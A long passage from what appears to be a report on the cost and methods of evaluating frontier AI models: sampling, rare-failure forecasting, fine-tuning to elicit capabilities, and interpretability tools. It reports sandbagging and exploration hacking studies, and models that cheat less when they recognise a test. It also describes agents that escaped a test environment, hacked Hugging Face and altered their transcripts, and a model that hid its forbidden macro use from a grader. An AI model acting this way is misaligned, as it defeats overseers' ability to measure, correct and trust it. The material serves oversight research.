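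The trials used public question-and-answer and writing benchmarks, where ten repeats are affordable. An agent test with five runs per task has fewer runs to cut, although AISI's *Optimal stopping* argues that skipping even a few is worthwhile when each run is long and expensive. The stated precision can also be too optimistic. In one set of simulations with pass-or-fail scores, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

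### Predicting long runs from short ones

Most of the money spent evaluating agents goes on large token budgets, so predicting long runs from short ones would save the most. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examine how far this is possible. Average success rises steadily with each doubling of the budget, which they explain as the sum of many separate curves, one per task. On any one task, the chance of success is near zero until the budget approaches the amount that task requires, then climbs in an S-shape.

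A run that stops at a million tokens without success still shows that the task takes more than a million. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study in the same way. Jorgensen and colleagues used a statistical model that includes such unfinished runs, and could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use up to 26.8 billion.

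It is easier to tell model generations apart than to find out what the newer one can do. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models succeed at tasks earlier models could not do, and that it is hard to predict which tasks these will be. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so forecasts are weakest for the tasks that account for most of the progress.

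Many short runs cannot replace one long run either. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run. If a task takes around 20 million tokens, twenty runs of 1 million will almost certainly all fail, and they cost as much in total as one run of 20 million that might succeed. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep raising budgets, with forecasts as a supplement.

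### Estimating failures too rare to see

A model can pass every test in a set and still have a small chance of failing some of them. If it complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a single answer will probably look safe, but that 1% can be measured. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast what would happen with far more requests than they tested.

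For each request in a small set, they first measured the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. Statistical theory suggests that the highest scores in a growing sample should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the sample size, so they fitted a line through the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

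For a hundredfold saving, that is accurate enough to give a warning, but hardly enough to certify a model as safe. The line depends on only ten points, and Jones and colleagues tested it over no more than three orders of magnitude, while real use may be millions of times larger than the test. Measuring p can also take a lot of compute. It takes little for one exact wording, if the evaluator can read the model's token probabilities. But to cover any useful answer, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, which is at least a million in total.

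The forecast also assumes that requests after release will be of the same kinds as those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This can happen when real use includes a rare type of prompt that is missing from the test set.

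Importance sampling makes the failure more common on purpose and then corrects for it. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, away from refusal. They sampled answers from this version and gave each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

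If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, each occurrence gets a weight of one thousandth. The average of the weights then estimates how often the original model would do harm. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The same work shows how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

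If 500 runs could replace 30,000 in an agent test, the cost would fall from $5 million to $84,000. But Angell and colleagues tested the method on short answers from small open models, and it requires access to a model's internals. Long runs would also be harder because the weight is a product over every token the model writes. Small differences multiply over thousands of tokens, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

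Outsiders can search for the worst failures without such access, but searching alone does not measure how likely those failures are in normal use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that both finds such failures and estimates their likelihood, and uses it to estimate how often 12 models, including two frontier models, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Each estimate covers only one failure that the evaluator has already defined and one assumed mix of prompts, so it cannot be used to detect failures that nobody thought to look for.

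### Sharing the records

Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, and most of them publish only a final score. Hugging Face argues that reusing each expensive run just once would save more money than all the compression methods together. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on evaluation methods, has a project called Every Eval Ever, which provides a common format for evaluation records and software to convert logs from tools such as AISI's Inspect. Ndzomga asks for a simpler format, a single file with one row for each agent and task. The middling-difficulty filter requires such data because an evaluator has to know which tasks earlier agents solved.

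Shared records help only when the model version, scaffold and token budget match what the next evaluator needs, and none exist on the day a new model comes out. Records of dangerous-capability tests are also risky to publish, because they may contain working attacks and the tasks could end up in later models' training data. Overseers could exchange those records privately.

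## Fine-tuning a model to bring out its full abilities

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but if a model refuses to answer or holds back, every run understates its ability in the same way. Larger token budgets correct some of this. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small amount of data, can correct much more. It can cost a few thousand dollars or a large share of the original training cost, depending on the method and whose efforts the evaluator is trying to match.

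### Why prompting can understate ability

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score zero on questions it is able to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on a set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. That score reflects the model's safeguards and doesn't measure its knowledge of the subject. Because gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and train it further.

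Other models try to answer but lack the right tools or don't use them well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work that raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times through changes that included giving models tools and letting them reason step by step.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A model might hide an ability for its own reasons, a dishonest developer might train it to fail tests, or an honest developer might try to delete dangerous knowledge but only hide it.

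Fine-tuning can help in all of these cases because it trains the model to do the task well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that it gives a more reliable upper bound on dangerous ability and is most valuable for models that users can modify themselves. An outside evaluator can fine-tune a model only if the developer allows it or the model is open-weight.

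### Supervised fine-tuning costs very little

Supervised fine-tuning on good example answers takes about 6N FLOP per token, the same as pre-training, so the number of parameters cancels out again:

cost of fine-tuning ÷ cost of pre-training = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pre-training tokens

For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, 100 million tokens of fine-tuning examples equal 0.0007% of the pre-training total. If pre-training cost $500 million, fine-tuning at the same cost per token would cost about $3,300, or $33,000 if the model goes through the examples ten times.

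Testing a fine-tuned model can easily cost more than the fine-tuning itself. Evaluators don't know in advance how much training will work best, so they save several versions and test each one. A round of AISI's cyber challenges costs $3,600, so testing ten versions would cost $36,000.

The main survey of these costs, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), is now three years old. It reviewed published methods for improving a model after pre-training and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improved model scored as well as the original would have with five times the training compute.

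| Method | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | 0.01% | over 13 on question answering |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | 0.1% | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Learning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | 0.31% | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests |
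| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | about 10 |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | 10% | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures leave out staff time. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and did not have much confidence in any single estimate of the gains. Some methods took little compute to set up but a lot to use, such as one that generated 100 solutions to every problem and picked the best.

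The shares would be even lower for a current model, because the same examples are a smaller fraction of a larger training set. The gains would probably be lower too, because developers now teach their models to follow instructions and use tools before release.

### How few examples recover a hidden ability

To test whether fine-tuning can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model known to have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password and compared the resulting scores with those the models got with it.

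On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject often unlocked others. For instance, a model locked in both programming and mathematics recovered in both after training on only one.

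The method failed when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, scored higher than Llama but often well below their own scores with the password, regardless of the number of examples. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the best human experts, nobody can write good enough examples.

In that situation, an evaluator who can at least recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but it worked badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B hardly ever solves such problems, so reinforcement learning had few if any successful attempts to strengthen.

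Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock at the end of training, and changes made that late are often easy to undo. In one experiment, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small.

### Looking for underperformance without knowing the answer

An overseer doesn't know whether a model is performing below its abilities. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, recreated this situation in a game. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which two.

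In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal activations, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. In the second round, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then checked whether the suspect model's scores rose. This conclusively identified one of the two underperforming models, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

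The other underperforming model held back on just one test, a set of hacking tasks that required tools. The team ran out of time to set up training for that test. When the researchers did so after the game, training on a single example raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tests had not helped, so an evaluator has to fine-tune for each ability separately.

Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Honest models' scores also sometimes rose by 10 points, because they were learning something new. On the hacking tasks, the password raised the underperforming model's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from fine-tuning may have been new ability. Whether the ability was hidden or new matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to accuse a developer of cheating, but hardly at all to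 one worried about misuse, because a misuser could train the model in the same way.

The compute for this kind of training costs very little. Staff time costs more. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, 240 person-hours come to $28,800, which excludes most of the time the team spent developing its methods.

Researchers have looked for methods that need no examples. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that small random changes to the parameters often improve a model that is holding back but make an honest model worse. Taylor and colleagues found the effect too unreliable to tell the two apart. The method also requires repeating the test for many levels and samples of noise, which is expensive when the test is a long agent task.

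Later work has had more success. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations to match those of an honest reference. This recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the adjustment depends on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the underperformance. *Propensities Please* (2026) instead uses fine-tuning to make a model believe that a harmless test measures dangerous abilities, then checks whether the model's score drops.

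A model might also resist the training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) taught models to avoid good attempts during reinforcement learning, which kept the training from bringing out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research. The researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about avoiding good attempts when they have enough information about how they are being trained.

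Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning may bring out a model's full abilities. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports that using them in that order reliably brought out hidden ability, even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* notes that the tasks were short, that the researchers had created the underperformance artificially, and that the method works only if the model can't distinguish training from real use.

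### Reinforcement learning can cost far more

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2N FLOP to generate each token in reinforcement learning and 6N to train on it. The total of 8N is a third more than the 6N per token in pre-training, but with chips at 10% utilisation instead of 35%, each token costs about 4.7 times as much.

The table applies these figures to a model whose pre-training used 15 trillion tokens and cost $500 million. The fine-tuning token counts are only examples.

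| Further training | Tokens | Share of pre-training FLOP | Cost | Share of pre-training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 million | 0.0007% | $3,300 | 0.0007% |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill | 10 billion | 0.09% | $1.6 million | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on many skills | 1 trillion | 9% | $156 million | 31% |

The number of tokens a fine-tuning run needs depends largely on the length of each attempt. One method that Greenblatt and colleagues used took 32,000 attempts. If each attempt cost $10, the average for AISI's cyber tasks, generating them would cost $320,000. At $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, they would cost $5.4 million. An evaluator who trains an agent on long tasks therefore pays for tens of thousands of long attempts, while an ordinary test needs only dozens or hundreds.

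Published costs vary just as widely. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its V3 model into R1, a reasoning model, cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with compute, including 100,000 on a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $200,000. The run took about three times as many GPU-hours as pre-training the similarly sized Pythia model, though probably on different chips.

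For the largest developers, this stage has grown to rival pre-training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. That trend is consistent with xAI's statement, but it may not continue in larger models, since the ones studied were tiny. An overseer who tried to repeat a frontier developer's reinforcement learning would need a budget close to the developer's.

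### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. They trained a version that no longer refused requests, then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not try to improve its ability to do AI research, because they thought that ability was too far from a dangerous level for a little more training to matter.

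Scores in biology rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at the tasks. But the new version beat o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time, on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point. In cybersecurity, scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model failed every attempt to break into a simulated network unless it received hints. Other methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points.

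Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so a little more on hacking tasks did not fix these problems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either cybersecurity or biology. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

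OpenAI did not publish the experiment's cost. Wallace and colleagues say only that they imagined an attacker who has technical expertise and a large computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but could not train such a model from scratch. That budget, one to ten million dollars, is 0.2% to 2% of a $500 million final training run. The share is far higher for cheaper models, since DeepSeek's figure for training all of V3 is also between one and ten million dollars.

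Even this effort may have missed some of the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and had little training data, none of which covered previously unknown flaws in real software. The model they tested also had weak agent skills by today's standards, so their result does not show that fine-tuning would add as little to a model from 2026.

### How much training makes a new model

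European law sets a rough threshold for when fine-tuning amounts to making a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 5 trillion, or 50,000 times the 100 million in the earlier example. Even a trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would use about a quarter of the permitted compute, although its dollar cost would be nearly a third that of pre-training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that few modifications should reach the threshold for now, but that the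 Commission expects more to reach it in future.

If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed figure. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risks, the law's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that went much further than ordinary fine-tuning. The information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. It involved no more than three dozen technical staff and 368 Nvidia B200 chips.

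The model's average score on a wide range of benchmarks rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its score on a test of legal work by agents rose from 70.6% to 85.7%, while its coding score fell by four points. Under the EU's counting method, the retraining took 4.6×10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's model uses 17 billion parameters per token, so if its pre-training covered between 15 and 30 trillion tokens, the retraining took between 15% and 30% as much compute as the pre-training. Because the original model was fairly cheap to train, a company outside the AI industry could come close to the legal threshold for under half a million dollars.

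### Whose effort should an overseer match?

There is always a way to improve a model further, so an evaluator has to decide where to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that the evaluator put in about as much effort as "a motivated bad actor" would, because a test for misuse should predict what people will be able to do with the model once they have it. If an ability emerges only after $150 million of further training, releasing the model does not give that ability to criminals with $1 million. Under this standard, an evaluator would need a misuser's budget, which is far smaller than a developer's.

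This standard is more expensive than it sounds because an overseer has to check every purpose a misuser might concentrate on. At $1.6 million for each skill, covering biology, cybersecurity and AI research would cost $4.8 million per model, or about 1% of a $500 million final training run. An overseer that did this for five releases a year would spend $24 million, which is a lot for a public body but a small part of the cost of building the models.

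Misusers also have more time than an overseer, who tests a model once with the methods available that month, because they can keep working on an open-weight or stolen model for years. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, where protective measures start at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one. The buffer requires no extra compute from the overseer, but the developer has to restrict some models that would have been safe.

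The standard does not save money if the misuser is a state. Outsiders can normally fine-tune a closed model only through a service its developer controls. A government that stole the parameters would avoid both those controls and the cost of pre-training. It could then afford the trillion tokens of reinforcement learning in the table, and an overseer would have to spend $156 million on a single model to match it. Even a team with $40 million, like the one at Thomson Reuters, has far more resources than the attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind.

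One reply is that a state with so much money and so many chips could train its own model, so theft adds only the difference between the stolen model and the one it could have trained. That difference may be small for the few states that can compete at the frontier, but it is much larger for a state that could pay for months of fine-tuning but lacks the people or chips to build a frontier model.

An overseer may not have to spend as much as the state, either. Reinforcement learning tends to improve scores along an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted such a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted how the model would perform after 100,000. An overseer could likewise spend a few million dollars on a run and estimate what more training would achieve. But predicting the result of a $156 million run from a $1.6 million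 one means extrapolating by a factor of 100, compared with 2 in the paper, and nobody has shown that this works for dangerous abilities.

The misuser standard also doesn't fit a model that underperforms on purpose. Such a model could use its hidden abilities without being fine-tuned, so the overseer has to find them even if no misuser would make the effort. So far, this has taken little compute when good examples exist. For abilities beyond those of human experts, the overseer may have to rely on reinforcement learning, and nobody yet knows how much would be enough.

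## Interpretability research on a model's internals

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and neither repeated runs nor larger budgets correct for that. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in an environment built to tempt models into shortcuts. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The study covered one environment and took a couple of days. Still, an overseer with a recognisable test might measure a 7% cheating rate for a model that cheats about five times as often elsewhere.

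Evaluators also read the reasoning that models write out before acting, but that record is not always reliable. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation, in which METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit those transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the internals of the main model involved.

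Interpretability research examines the activations that each layer of a model produces. These may show that the model has recognised a test even when its answer does not. Methods for reading activations cost anywhere from a few dollars to more than training the model.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one that detects test recognition, a researcher collects obvious tests and ordinary requests, runs the model on both and saves the activations from one layer. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

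probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The model itself does not change.

Nearly all the cost of training a probe comes from running the model on the examples. Ten thousand texts of 500 tokens make 5 million tokens, which by T ÷ 3D take about a ten-millionth of the compute for pre-training on 15 trillion tokens. If pre-training cost $500 million, running the model on these texts would cost about $55. Applying the finished probe takes even less compute. In a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 7,168 activations per layer, it takes about 14,000 FLOP per token, compared with about 100 billion for running the model.

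Developers can therefore run probes continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, or cheats to get a high score, and describes probes that detect this in real time.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires labelled examples. Obvious tests are easy to collect, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognise the format of a test rather than the model's internal representation of being tested. Examples of real deception are much scarcer.

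### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. Single activations seldom have a clear meaning, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has activations and spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. One part, the encoder, calculates the features, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations from them. Researchers train both parts to minimise a loss:

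loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations x̂ are from the originals x. The second multiplies each feature's strength fᵢ by the length of its decoder direction dᵢ and adds up the results, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. After training, researchers label the features an SAE has found by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images, and others to deception, power-seeking and security flaws. Artificially strengthening a feature changed what the model wrote, which is evidence that the model uses it. But a feature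 for lying shows only that the model can represent lying, and Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding more than that.

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest, which means that much of the extra compute was wasted.

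The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and the best results come from raising both. Finding rarer concepts requires larger SAEs. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the compute needed to find a full set of features with the method used at the time would "vastly exceed" the compute used to train the model.

Anthropic gave no figures, but a rough calculation makes the statement plausible. An SAE with 34 million features, on a model with 7,168 activations per layer, has about 480 billion parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 2.3×10^22 FLOP, or 0.005% of the 5×10^26 FLOP in the earlier example of a frontier run. If a full set needed a hundred times as many features and a hundred times as many training steps, one layer would take nearly half as much compute as the frontier run, and 60 layers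 would take almost 28 times as much. Both multipliers are invented, and nobody knows how many features a full set would contain.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

The best public figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). The paper describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

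Lieberum and colleagues report that training their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is not the model they studied. Google DeepMind (2024) gives a more useful share, about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. By the 6ND formula, GPT-3 took about 3.15×10^23 FLOP and Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion tokens, took about 4.3×10^23, so the two shares agree at around 6.4×10^22 FLOP. The 15% slightly overstates the compute needed to study one model, since it includes the SAEs for two other models.

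Training a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) took little compute. An SAE with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. That is about 0.01% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, and running the model to produce the activations adds 0.03%. The whole project took far more compute because it repeated this work for every layer, at three places in each layer and at several levels of sparsity.

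The project also needed about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of storage for activations. Activations from 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues kept the data because storing it for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as producing it again.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the work to all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as before, and training over 1 trillion parameters. The announcement gives no compute figure, so it is unclear whether the share of training compute rose or fell. The accompanying technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describes one saving, which was to fine-tune existing SAEs for the chat versions of the models instead of training new ones.

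Researchers have also found uses for incomplete sets of features. Anthropic analyzed Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 frontier model, with an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods. Anthropic still develops new SAE variants, including one in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that averages over turns of a conversation. McDougall and colleagues are less excited about new designs and more interested in applying existing SAEs. The 2024 statement about a full set of features still holds, but it does not describe the cost of a useful analysis.

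### Circuit tracing

An SAE shows which concepts are active at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find that out.

The main tool is the transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder learns to reproduce one step of the model's computation using features that are mostly zero, whereas an SAE learns to rebuild its own input. If researchers replace these steps with transcoders and hold the attention pattern fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear, so they can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. They draw the result as a network, called an attribution graph, and remove the parts that matter little for the token they want to explain.

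A more elaborate version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature in one layer contribute directly to all later layers, which gives simpler graphs. But it needs a set of weights for every pair of layers. A 20-layer model has 210 such pairs (counting each layer with itself), and a 60-layer model has 1,830. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, so compute grew roughly in line with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They built cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

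Each graph explains one token in one response, and someone has to interpret it. In practice, researchers often use a graph to check something they already suspect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model was given a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A graph supported the explanation that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied more on its own result.

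### Models that explain other models

Newer methods use a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that accepts activations in place of some words in its prompt and answers questions about them, such as whether the model is keeping a secret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Training took 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 H200-hours for one with 70 billion, or roughly $25 and $225 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The examples contain 65 million tokens, 0.0004% of a 15-trillion-token training set.

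Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to output hints about a secret word but never the word itself. An oracle trained without any activations from these models identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It consists of two modified copies of the model, a verbaliser that describes an activation list in English and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone:

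loss = ‖h − r(v(h))‖²

Here h is the activation list, v(h) is the verbaliser's description and r is the reconstructor. A better description gives a smaller error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with an SAE, whose features get their labels only after training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbaliser produced nonsense, and then improved both with reinforcement learning.

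The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, which is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,440. The researchers warn that the method may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, although Anthropic has built a version for Opus 4.6. Even a run costing a thousand times as much as Gemma's would come to $1.4 million, or 0.3% of a $500 million final training run.

Explaining a lot of text with the verbaliser can cost more than training it. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. AISI's cyber challenges involve 355 runs per model, and if each run contained 100,000 tokens of new text, explaining all of it would take 17.8 billion tokens. For a model whose pre-training cost $500 million, that would cost about $700,000 with chips at 10% utilisation, nearly 200 times the $3,600 cost of the runs themselves. Explaining 50 tokens from each run would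 cost about $350. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in even a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. More training does not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that extended training could make some auditing results worse. They reduced the number of false claims by changing the method.

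### What internal analysis has added to audits

Examining a model's internals has led auditors to causes of faults they might not have guessed from its behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker on faint evidence. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

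In another case, Mythos Preview used macros in a training task that forbade them and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions showed reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in the model's written output. Similarly, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that when that model took reckless actions, interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware they were transgressive.

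The most important use for an overseer is detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as test-aware if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations also counted as test-aware, but both were about designing evaluations.

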